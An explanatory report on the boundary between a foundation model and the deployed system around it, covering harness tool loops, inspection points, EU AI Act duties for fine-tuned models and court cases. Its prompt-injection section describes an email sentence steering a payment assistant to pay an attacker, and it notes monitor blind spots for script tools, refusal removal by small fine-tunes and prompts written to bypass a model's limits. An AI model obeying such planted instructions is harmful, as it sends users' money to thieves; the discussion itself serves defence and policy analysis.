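# Defining and enforcing the boundary of deployed foundation models and their tool use

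## What a deployed model consists of and what passes in and out of it

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on broad data and that many organisations then put to their own uses. Examples include the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The model itself is a file of trained numbers, called parameters or weights, and its boundary is fairly clear. The boundary is harder to draw once a company deploys the model, because it then runs alongside other software, including standing instructions, filters, databases, and programs that send email or move money. Several companies own these parts, and some of the parts change from day to day.

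The boundary matters to regulators, who must decide which company is responsible for what and when an altered copy counts as a new model. It matters just as much to operators. A model whose output triggers payments is riskier than one whose output only appears on a screen, and operators need a defined point at which they can monitor or stop activity.

*AI System-to-Model Innovation*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, uses the term "compound AI system" for the whole assembly of at least one model and components that "manipulate the data in ways not learned by the model". Such components include a search function and a program that calls the model several times and combines the answers.

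### An accounts assistant and its parts

In a hypothetical example, a software vendor sells small firms an accounts assistant, which it made by fine-tuning a developer's model (training it further) on thousands of old invoices. At one firm, an employee types a request to pay the invoice that a paper supplier emailed that morning. The assistant has to read the email, look up the supplier in the firm's records and pay £1,840 into the supplier's bank account. The job involves eight parts.

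| Part | What it does here | Who typically owns or controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the text so far into a next piece of text | The model's developer; a cloud host may run them |
| Adapter | A small set of extra trained parameters, attached to the frozen weights, that fits the model to invoices | The vendor, though the file may sit on the host's machines |
| System prompt | Standing instructions at the head of every request | The vendor, with additions from the developer |
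| Retrieval database | Supplier names, account numbers and past bills | The firm that uses the assistant |
| Filters | Score text on its way in or out as allowed or not | The developer, the host or the vendor, sometimes all of them |
| Harness | Ordinary software that feeds the model its input, reads its output and carries out its tool calls | The vendor; for some tools, the developer |
| Tools | Functions that read email, look up suppliers and make payments | The vendor writes the connection; the mail provider and the bank run the services behind it |
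| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions, such as the firm's usual payment day | The vendor stores them; the firm's staff supply the content |

Which of these belong to the model and which only to the system around it depends on how the model is defined, and the parties can have good reasons to want different definitions. Ownership is similarly split in the customer-service chatbot that *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh) uses as an illustration, where each party can generally see and control only the components it manages. Open weights are of limited help because the software around them can stay closed. The paper borrows the image of a blended soup that tastes off, where nobody can remove the ingredient responsible and the fault may lie in the combination.

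If the assistant pays a bill twice, the cause might be the adapter, a stale supplier record, a note in memory, or something the developer changed overnight. Even the system prompt has more than one author. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the company's interface adds its own system prompt whenever a customer supplies tools. For Claude Opus 5.5 in the default setting, that prompt is 286 tokens (words or fragments of words) long.

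### One request, step by step

The harness first assembles the input by joining the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, any notes from memory and the employee's request into a single sequence of tokens. OpenAI (2025) published the exact layout for its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. Every message opens with a marker and a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), and the messages follow one another in one string. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's software inserts the tool definitions into the system message as text, in a syntax the model was trained on.

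The model uses that sequence to compute a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks a stop. The accounts assistant's first output names the email tool, gives a search term as its argument, and ends with the marker for a tool call, which stops generation. The output so far is a short piece of structured text, and nothing has accessed the mailbox.

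The harness then reads the tool's name and arguments from the model's text, runs the matching function and gets back the email with the invoice. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives only the function's result and the vendor's description of the function, not its code.

The harness appends that result to the sequence and runs the model again on the whole sequence. The second pass produces a call to the supplier lookup, the third a call to the payment tool with an amount and an account number, and the fourth a sentence reporting the payment to the employee. The model has produced four stretches of text, three of them tool calls, and the harness has sent the bank the request for the one transfer of money.

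Because a tool call is only text until the harness runs it, the vendor can add a check before that happens. A check is useful even if nobody means any harm, because the model may guess a missing value. Anthropic notes that a Claude model asked for the weather with no place given may supply New York. A guessed account number would look like any other. OpenAI offers a "strict" setting that holds calls to the declared format, which deals with missing fields but doesn't catch a well-formed number that is wrong. OpenAI also advises developers not to have the model fill in values the code already has. In its example, a refund function takes no order number because the application supplies it. The accounts vendor could likewise have the harness copy the account number straight from the supplier record.

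The vendor cannot always use this gap, though. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and code execution on its own servers and repeats the loop there, so several searches may finish before the vendor's software receives a reply. That reply usually lists actions that have already happened.

### Where someone can inspect the traffic

The invoice passes six places where a person or a program could examine it or its consequences.

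A filter can scan the employee's request and the text of the email before they reach the model. A probe (a small classifier that works on the network's internal activations) can check for signs of trouble while the model is still generating text, but only whoever runs the weights can install one. Another filter can score the output before the employee sees it. When the model makes a tool call, the harness receives the proposed payment with payee and amount in separate fields and can compare them with a rule. The operating system controls which files and programs a running tool can access. A network gateway can monitor which servers the machine contacts and refuse the connection.

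Inspection points further down that list cover more activity but reveal less about what it means. An inspector at the tool call can see that someone is about to pay £1,840 to a paper supplier, while an inspector at the network may see only encrypted data on its way to a bank. However, *Kairos* (2026) points out that, for agents (models in a harness that lets them take many steps with tools), a monitor at the tool call sees only the actions that the agent declares. This matters little for a fixed payment function. But if the vendor also gives the assistant a tool for running scripts, the declared action is "run this script", and what the script then does is visible only at the operating system and the network.

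### Prompt injection

Suppose an email from the supplier, or from someone posing as the supplier, contains a sentence asking the assistant to pay a different account. If the model treats that sentence as an instruction, the result is a prompt injection. The employee may never see the sentence. *SecPO* (2026) defines the attack as one in which the user is benign and the outside data are malicious, and counts it as successful if the model completes the task the attacker planted. When a user tries to talk the model out of its own rules, the attack is usually called a jailbreak instead.

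*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) contains a formal case very close to the accounts assistant, in which an agent has to pay a single bill. Planted text leads the agent to pay the attacker first and then the bill. If a planner writes a fixed plan before any untrusted text comes in, the plan has only one payment command, so the agent pays at most once.

This happens because the loop described above returns the email as a tool result, in the same sequence of tokens as the employee's request. Role markers label the result. In OpenAI's format, tool messages rank lowest of the five roles when instructions conflict; in Anthropic's interface, the harness returns tool results inside a message with the user's role. But these markers are also tokens, and although training makes a model tend to follow them, no mechanism enforces them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language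 Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such markers useful engineering practice that does "not create a hard security boundary".

Telephone networks once had the same problem. They carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a whistle could pass for a command (Schneier, 2024, *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*). A new standard fixed this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. A similar fix protects databases from malicious text in web forms. The programmer sends the command and the user's text separately, and the database engine never interprets the text as a command.

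Whether language models can have such a fix is disputed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C doubts that they can, arguing that a model does not distinguish data from instructions and only ever predicts the next token. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in present designs. Once trusted and untrusted tokens become vectors in one shared space, no procedure can reliably recover where each came from. The untrusted tokens also feed into the computation that determines what the model does next, and no finite amount of training can cover every rewording of an attack.

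However, the theorem applies only to architectures that don't enforce a separation of control and data. The paper compares prompt injection to the buffer overflow, an old class of software flaw that took decades of partial defences and new programming languages to contain, and calls for a structural separation in future models. The disagreement with David C is therefore about whether anyone can build a useful model with separate channels for control and data. The proof also doesn't establish how often attacks succeed against a given defence, which is what a vendor would most like to know. In the meantime, David C advises concentrating on ordinary, predictable software that limits what the system can do, whatever text reaches the model.

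### Four older ideas from computer security

That advice goes back to the early 1970s, when security specialists were working out how to handle hostile users on computers that several people could use at once. Manufacturers had been selling such computers since the mid-1960s. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported to the US Air Force that operating systems of the day ran to more than 100,000 instructions, nearly all with total privilege, so nobody could check them. The report proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a running program makes to data, another program or a device against what the program's user is allowed to do. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism: nobody can tamper with it, every reference goes through it, and it is small enough to analyse and test.

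A few lines of harness code that check a payee against an approved list could meet all three. A second language model that judges whether a payment looks suspicious cannot meet the last one, since nobody knows how to verify billions of parameters. The second model may still be worth having, but it gives a different kind of assurance.

Anderson's second condition became a separate design principle in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder named it complete mediation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They pictured a wall around each object, with a guarded door. The guard needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and this requirement is hard to meet with language models. When the accounts assistant asks for a payment, the guard sees only a request from the accounts assistant. The guard can't tell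 whether the request originated with the employee or with a sentence in the email, because that information was lost in the shared sequence.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes this loss of origin in a program far simpler than a language model, a compiler at a commercial computing service. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

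No check had failed, but the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and could not state which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it. A harness follows the same reasoning when it passes the supplier's verified account to the payment tool instead of accepting any account number that appears in the model's text. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because engineers can only reduce the risk that a model will be confused, whereas they could repair Hardy's compiler.

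*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes how a program can leak information. A customer gives private data to a borrowed program and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass them to its owner. Forbidding unauthorized access doesn't help, because the program needs the data to do its work. The program can keep the data until its owner next calls it, write them to a file, or send them in a message. It can also encode them in the bill for its services, or vary its load on the machine so that another program can detect the signal from the change in speed. Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody meant for communication.

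The accounts assistant could leak information in similar ways. Its memory could carry one client's figures into another client's session, and the reference field on a payment is a small legitimate channel to the payee. Lampson's rule for such channels, "masking", was that the caller must determine everything that goes into them. Here, the harness would fill in the reference field from the invoice number. If the customer can accept some leakage, a less demanding option is to limit how much information the channel can carry.

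Lampson also stressed that confinement constrains a program when it runs, whatever its internals. That is a large part of its appeal for models, whose internals nobody can fully understand.

### Confinement and authorization

Lampson applied the term "confinement" to data. In work on agents, it covers effects of every kind, including payments. An agent is confined if it can affect things outside its environment only through the monitor. Authorization is the decision about which of those effects to allow. Anderson had already distinguished the two, describing the checking mechanism as "a device to provide containment of programs in execution" and placing the record of each user's rights in a separate mechanism around it.

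The rule and the confinement can fail independently. If the vendor writes a flawless payment rule but leaves the script tool an open connection to the bank, confinement has failed. If the vendor closes every route except the one through the monitor, but the rule is to pay whatever account the supplier record contains, someone can alter the record. The monitor will then apply the rule as written and let the payment go to a thief. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing such rules with a computer-checked core, acknowledges the same limit: a compromised directory can return a wrong address while the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly, and no monitor can enforce a requirement that is missing from its policy.

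Authorization is the harder of the two to get right, because the correct answer often depends on where a piece of text came from and what the user had in mind. *Kairos* concludes that a monitor that can only allow or refuse must either block some honest work or let some attacks through. The rules in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* illustrate this with a payment. A "fence" withdraws dangerous tools by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, which is safe but would leave the accounts assistant unable to pay any invoice it had read. A "call budget" of one payment would let the attacker's payment through and refuse the genuine bill if the attacker's came first. User approval for the next payment, whatever it is, has the same weakness. Approval for one exact call, with payee and amount fixed, ties the decision to the bill the employee meant, provided that the employee checks the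 account number before agreeing.

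## A test for which parts belong to the model and which to the system

A harness can check a payment even if no one has decided where the model ends. Lawmakers can't leave that boundary unsettled as easily, because they assign duties to companies according to what each one supplies. The European Union's AI Act places one set of duties on providers of general-purpose models and another on providers of high-risk AI systems. Under such a law, it may matter whether the accounts assistant's mistake came from its adapter or its system prompt, even though the same vendor made both.

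In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) looked for an agreed boundary between the two but found none. They screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", a tally that includes some duplicates. Many of the model definitions described a model only as part of a system or covered only one kind of model. The AI Act, for instance, defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model".

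### How the OECD's wording changed

Sun and colleagues trace most of the official definitions to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and through it to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In the textbook, a model is a program's internal picture of the world, which helps the program predict what it cannot observe, such as food going off in a closed fridge. Another part of the program decides what to do.

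In 2019 the OECD still separated these two roles. It defined a model as "an actionable representation of all or part of the external environment" and called whatever turns inputs into recommendations, predictions or decisions "operational logic". Under these definitions, the accounts assistant's supplier records could arguably count as a model, since they represent part of the assistant's environment. The neural network that requests a payment would be operational logic.

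The OECD merged the two roles when it simplified its scheme in 2022. In the new diagram, "AI model" replaced "operational logic", but the written definition still described the model as a representation. The OECD also wrote that a model "interacts with" its environment. Sun and colleagues object that a model's output can inform an action but another component has to carry it out, as the harness did with the supplier's invoice.

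By 2024 the OECD also wanted to cover programs that learn which action to take without any representation of the world. In its new memorandum, it described a model as "a core component of an AI system used to make inferences". Inference is the step in which a model computes an output from an input. Elsewhere, the OECD described a model as a representation, a function from inputs to outputs, a simulation of how the environment changes, or a policy for choosing actions. It conceded that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist".

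The meaning of "model" drifted for a decent reason. Language models got their name because they began as statistical models of text. Fine-tuning makes them more useful but, strictly speaking, worse representations of the text they learned from. For example, they produce less offensive language than their training data contain. People still consider them models after fine-tuning, so Sun and colleagues accept the newer sense, in which the model is the part that does the reasoning.

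Several other institutions drew on the OECD's definition of an AI system. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) used the 2019 report in its 2022 standard on AI terminology, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted its 2023 definition from both. The European Commission adapted the 2019 wording for its 2021 draft of the AI Act. The final Act's definition is close to the OECD's revised one, which the OECD wrote with the European negotiations in mind.

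This line of texts mainly passed down the definition of a system. ISO kept its own older definition of "model", and the European legislators did not define the term. Under the Act's recitals, a model needs something more, such as a user interface, to become a system, but the recitals do not list what belongs to the model. The OECD's memorandum "intentionally does not address the issue of liability and responsibility for AI systems", but European officials now have to assign legal duties using much the same vocabulary.

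### Two questions for each part

Sun and colleagues propose working definitions for systems based on neural networks. A model is "trained parameters and their architecture", where the architecture specifies the calculation that uses the parameters. A system is one or more models, an interface that receives inputs from an environment and returns outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these with any other components.

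Sun and colleagues derived the first definition from the OECD's 2024 memorandum. The memorandum describes a model as a core component for making inferences, with parameters that change while developers build it and usually stay fixed once it is in use. Sun and colleagues reduced these three features to two questions, whether the part is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters.

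| Part | Component of the system? | Trained parameters? | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User's prompt | No, an input | No | No |
| Activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes for one input) | Not really | No | No |
| System prompt | No, an input | No | No |
| Retrieval database | Yes, if built in | No | No |
| Temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each token) | No, a setting | No | No |
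| Filter that applies fixed rules | Yes | No | No |
| Filter that learned from examples | Yes | Yes | "In some cases" |
| Adapter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entry for the system prompt is debatable. Sun and colleagues accept in their text that a stored system prompt can be a core component of the system, which seems right for instructions that a vendor saves and sends with every request. Either way, the prompt is outside the model because it fails the second question.

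Architecture would also fail the second question, since nobody trains it. Sun and colleagues include it because a file of numbers cannot compute anything without a specification of which numbers to multiply, in what order, and what to do with the results. They use "architecture" to mean that full specification, not a family name such as "transformer", which covers thousands of different networks.

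Under Sun and colleagues' rule, trained parts belong to one model if they work together to produce a single inference and none of them can produce that inference separately. An adapter is therefore part of the model. The accounts vendor's adapter, for example, adjusts the calculation in the developer's weights and is useless without them. A "mixture of experts", a network in which a trained router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, also counts as one model under this rule.

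By this test, the accounts assistant's model includes the developer's weights and the vendor's adapter. The system prompt, the supplier records, the harness, the memory and any filters that only apply fixed rules belong to the system. The functions that the vendor wrote for reading email and making payments presumably do too, though Sun and colleagues leave open whether an agent's tools, or the data in a retrieval database, are part of the system. It would be odd to include the bank's servers, which the vendor can neither inspect nor change. The employee's request and the supplier's email are inputs and belong to neither the model nor the system.

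Under this test, the edge of the model does not separate one company's work from another's. The developer made the weights and the vendor made the adapter, so a single model has two makers. The vendor could also change the assistant's behaviour a great deal by rewriting the system prompt, without touching the model. The test sorts parts by what they consist of, which is a poor guide to how much they matter. Sun and colleagues acknowledge something similar about training, where a little fine-tuning can change behaviour sharply and a much larger update may change it less. They do not try to settle when a modified model becomes a new one.

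### Filters, probes and packages

A filter that learned from examples passes both questions, but Sun and colleagues answer only "in some cases" without saying which. Later in the paper, they treat output filters as system components without qualification. The problem seems to be that their simplified test omits the word "core" from the OECD's wording. The OECD's test is whether a part is *core* to making inferences, and a filter arguably isn't, because the model can still generate text without it.

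Their rule for adapters offers a solution. A trained filter can score text without the main model, so it is a separate, smaller model, and a system may contain several models. On this reading, an accounts vendor that swaps one filter for another changes its system but not the developer's model. The distinction matters in practice because a company that modifies a general-purpose model may take on a provider's duties under the AI Act.

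A probe is harder to place, and Sun and colleagues do not classify it. Like an adapter, it has trained parameters and can't work alone, because its input is the main model's activations. But there are two inferences, since the weights produce the next token without the probe, while the probe's score requires both. Read strictly, the rule yields one model made of the weights and a larger one that also includes the probe. Sun and colleagues allow one model to sit inside another, so this is not a contradiction, but a regulator could do little with it. It would be more practical to ask whether removing a part changes the probabilities the model computes for the next token. Removing the adapter changes them and removing the probe does not, which is a good reason to count the probe as part of the system rather than the model.

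Commercial providers often sell the weights, filters and system prompt as one package and call it all a model. Sun and colleagues argue that this does not change what the product consists of, "any more than packaging changes the nature of the packaged product". If a product clearly contains a model, its provider keeps a model provider's duties, whatever else the product contains. A company therefore can't shed those duties by adding a filter and renaming the result a system.

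Some companies have renamed their safety documents as the packages they deploy have grown. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 in 2020 and a "system card" for GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic made the same change between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro in 2025, although the document also covers product-level safety filtering.

The reply about packaging is correct, but it gives outsiders little help. A tester who reaches the product only through the provider's interface measures the whole package at once, and the results hold only while the filters stay in place. The European code of practice for general-purpose models even encourages this mixture by listing input and output filtering among the ways a provider can reduce a model's risks. Sun and colleagues endorse a proposal that every provider should state in its documentation where it considers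 its model to end. They also accept that companies may draw different lines in their contracts, provided that some identifiable company bears each duty. If lawmakers want to regulate more than the model, Sun and colleagues think they should do so explicitly, without changing the meaning of "model".

### AlienChat

Courts have already dealt with such packages. AlienChat was a Chinese companion app whose users chatted with AI characters. Its developers connected it to a foreign large language model, wrote the system prompts and launched it in June 2023. They promoted it with a chart of popular characters and rewards for the people who created them. According to the first-instance judgment, as summarised in 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026), more than 24,000 users paid over 3.63 million yuan in fees. Police sampled 12,495 chats from 150 of those users and classed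 3,618 as obscene. Of the 150 users, 141 had at least one such chat.

In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted two of the people behind the app of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced one of them to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. The court found that they had written and modified system prompts to get past the language model's ethical limits.

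The defence blamed the model. Zhou Xiaoyang, a lawyer for one of the two developers, argued in the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) that the foreign models of the time were prone to pornographic replies, and that technical experts had testified to this. Zhou said the client had edited the prompt only to make the model more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs. By Zhou's account, however, the prompt also told the model to expect explicit sexual content.

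Sun and colleagues conclude that their definitions lead to the court's result, because the developers had changed the system's behaviour without modifying the model. This goes slightly too far, since the definitions establish which part the developers changed, but not whether the change caused the obscene chats. To find that out, someone would have to run the same model on the same conversations with and without the rewritten prompt. Even if the model had been just as explicit without that prompt, a court could still have blamed the developers for offering such a model to paying customers. The company that made the model was not on trial, so the judges did not have to divide the blame between it and the developers.

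The appeal ended on 3 December 2026, when the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court upheld both sentences but changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" obscene material. 刘 (2026) reported in the Beijing News article *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* that prosecutors had indicted the pair for dissemination alone, while the district court had convicted them of production alone, largely because of the system prompts. Dissemination presumably depends less on which component shaped the words, so the line between model and system matters less under the wider offence.

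法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, relied on the defendants' control of the service. Six people had built a service that produced obscene chats and pictures, partly by rewriting system prompts. The judge, Zhu Zhanglin, said they had "trained" a general tool into a criminal one. Under Sun and colleagues' test, rewriting a prompt does not count as training. The judge's wording did not affect the verdict, however, because the court reasoned that users could choose characters and type instructions only within a framework that the defendants had built and controlled.

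### ChatGPT in Italy and Clearview's database

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered a temporary halt to ChatGPT in the country. The order applied to the service, but part of the problem was in the model's weights, since one of the Garante's objections was that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train the model. OpenAI restored the service after giving users more information and more rights over their data, but it did not publicly clarify whether it had removed or isolated the personal data used in earlier training.

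Sun and colleagues would assign a dispute over training data to the model and a dispute over data that the service looks up while running to the system. The OECD, in explaining its 2024 memorandum, used the word "input" for both, so the separation is an improvement. It would help most when one company supplies the model and another supplies the service. The accounts vendor could delete a supplier's record in minutes, but it could not remove a person's details from another company's model weights. In Italy, OpenAI supplied both the model and the service, so it would have had to act either way.

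The definition also would not have saved the fine that followed. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros, partly over its use of personal data for training. A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. Sun and colleagues' paper, dated the same day, still lists it as a penalty. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the court held that Italy had no authority to judge OpenAI, but it did not clear the company of the underlying complaint.

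Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, came closest to arguing for the line that Sun and colleagues draw. It had collected billions of photographs from public websites and converted the faces into embeddings, lists of numbers that its software compares with a new photograph. Clearview maintained that the recognition algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database. A 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union followed that division. Clearview agreed not to give most private companies in the United States access to the database, but it could still sell the algorithm on its own. Regulators in the European Union, Canada and Australia treated the embeddings as biometric data about identifiable people, and Clearview could not continue operating there.

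Under the two-question test, the algorithm is a model and the database is a system component, as in the settlement. The foreign regulators could accept that classification and still reach their own decisions, because whether an embedding counts as biometric data is a separate legal question. Sun and colleagues also claim that training data fall "within the scope of the model" because they shape its parameters. This fits their test badly, since a developer can delete a training set without changing the weights. But if the claim holds, it weakens Clearview's position, because an objection to the scraped photographs that Clearview used for training would apply to every buyer's copy of the algorithm, with or without the database.

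## The European Union's rule for when a fine-tuned model counts as a new one

The developer and the vendor both helped make the accounts assistant's model, and European officials need to know which of them is responsible for it. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market under its own name. The vendor is clearly the provider of a system, but it also counts as the provider of a model only if its fine-tuning turned the developer's model into a new one.

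### The duties at stake

Any provider of a general-purpose model must document it, pass information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Their providers must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

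Both categories depend largely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations.

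A system provider's duties depend more on what the system does. The Act bans a few practices such as harmful manipulation, requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and sets stricter requirements for high-risk uses. Paying a paper supplier doesn't obviously fall into a high-risk category, so the vendor's duties as a system provider are probably light. The vendor therefore has good reason to care whether it is also a model provider.

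Recital 97 of the Act states that models "may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models", but neither the recital nor the Act's articles specify when this happens. A recital explains a law without creating duties. The Commission set out conditions in its July 2025 guidelines. These do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the Act's duties for models, and it intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines.

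### One third of the original compute

The Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model to be the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For large language models of the standard dense design, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the guidelines give an approximate formula:

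compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how the parameters should change. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning the whole model on 1 billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which is 1/5,000 of the threshold.

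The number of parameters cancels out of this comparison. A company that retrains the whole of such a model therefore crosses the threshold if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, or 5 trillion in this case. If the accounts vendor trained on 10,000 invoices of 1,000 tokens each, it would be about 500,000 times below the threshold. Its actual compute would be lower still, because training an adapter skips part of the calculation for the frozen weights.

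The vendor may not know how much compute the developer used, since many developers keep this secret. If the vendor cannot find out or estimate the amount, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

| What the modifier knows about the original model | Threshold for the modification | Equivalent in tokens for 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| It took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion |
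| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 79 billion |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 trillion |

The fallback figures are deliberately low. Training a general-purpose model normally takes at least 10²³ operations, so a third of its true compute is rarely below the fallback. A company that stays under the fallback can therefore be fairly sure that it is also under the real threshold. However, if a developer doesn't disclose its training compute, the test can become much stricter for everyone who modifies the model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the fallback is about 60 times lower than the true threshold, although fine-tuning on a billion tokens would still use far less compute than the fallback.

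When a company's fine-tuned model counts as new and has no systemic risk, the company need only document what it changed, and its copyright policy and data summary need only cover the data used in the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The company must then notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the systemic-risk duties, which the guidelines do not explicitly limit to the modification.

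A modification can also push a model into the systemic-risk category. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and another company continues the training with 3 × 10²⁴. The second company becomes a provider because it has used more than a third of the original compute. The Commission also counts the compute behind any existing weights that a model incorporates, so the modified model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. The second company would therefore have all the duties for a model with systemic risk, even though the original model was below the threshold.

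The word "indicative" leaves some room for argument. The Commission gives exceptions to the 10²³ threshold in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. The guidelines give no such exceptions to the one-third threshold, and the Commission's *General FAQ* presents the fraction as the test. A company that changes a model drastically with little training can't be certain whether the principle or the threshold would decide its case, though it would probably rely on the threshold.

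### Changes by the original developer

The one-third rule applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, the first long training on broad data. Anything the same provider does to the model after that run, before or after release, counts as part of the same model, so a provider could double the compute with further training and still have the same model in law.

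The label "new model" mostly shows who is responsible for the model. The same extra training, with the same effect on the weights, produces a new model if a customer does it but not if the original developer does. The developer's duties continue throughout the model's life, so the rule doesn't give developers a loophole. They must keep the documentation up to date and, for models with systemic risk, assess the risks continuously.

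It is not always clear who modified a model, because many companies fine-tune through a developer's online interface and never hold the weights. In a footnote, the Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor in such cases. If the accounts vendor sent its invoices to the developer, and the developer trained and stored the adapter, the developer might count as the modifier. The result would then count as the same model, however much compute the training took.

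The guidelines also have no rule for a series of modifications. If three companies in turn each add 30% of the original compute, none exceeds the threshold on its own, though together they nearly double the training compute.

### Large effects from little or no compute

Sun and colleagues observe that a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour sharply, which is a problem for any rule based on compute. A few hundred training examples can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests. For the 70-billion-parameter model, training on 300 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 17 million times less than the threshold. Most people would call the loss of those refusals a significant change in risk, but under the compute threshold alone, the company that fine-tuned the model would have no duties as a model provider.

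The Commission argues that a company making a very large modification should take on the risk duties because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a change will affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes and address them in its own risk assessment. That is plausible for common kinds of fine-tuning, including the removal of refusals, which any provider should expect by now, but less plausible for fine-tuning on a small, specialised data set that the provider has never seen. Even if the provider foresees a change, it may be unable to prevent it once others have the weights.

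The method of counting compute leaves further gaps. A company can improve a model by training it on the answers of a much stronger one (distillation). When providers add up the improved model's cumulative compute, they don't have to include the compute used to train the stronger model, but they must include the compute used to generate the answers if those answers are not public.

Adding a search function, a database or a payment tool involves no training, so it cannot reach the threshold. This is consistent with treating those parts as belonging to the system. Tools still add to the danger, and under the Act the Commission can consider a model's tools when deciding whether to designate it as having systemic risk. But the resulting duties fall on the model's provider, who may not be the company that added the tools.

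### Why the Commission chose compute

The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". But compute combines the size of a model and the amount of training data into one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. Companies can also make the estimate before training starts, early enough to help them plan, unlike a test of the finished model.

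A fraction has an advantage over a fixed amount because it largely cancels out the size of the model, as in the arithmetic above. Training on the same data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed threshold would catch modest changes to large models and miss extensive changes to small ones.

The Commission set the threshold at a third because it wanted to spare most companies that adapt models, and it accepted that few modifications would currently reach it. It described the criterion as "primarily forward-looking" because it expected companies to use more compute on modifications in future.

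The Commission's strongest reason is that a modification that uses a third of the original compute has probably also used a great deal of new data, which makes a new copyright policy and data summary worthwhile. A public summary of 10,000 invoices would be of little use. Compute is therefore a sensible trigger for the duties about documentation and data. It is a much weaker trigger for the duties about systemic risk, because even a small amount of data can teach a model something dangerous.

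### Behavioural tests, lists and California's SB 53

One alternative is to base the decision on directly measured changes in the model's behaviour, as Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. They wrote the study for the Commission's research service, but it does not necessarily represent the Commission's position.

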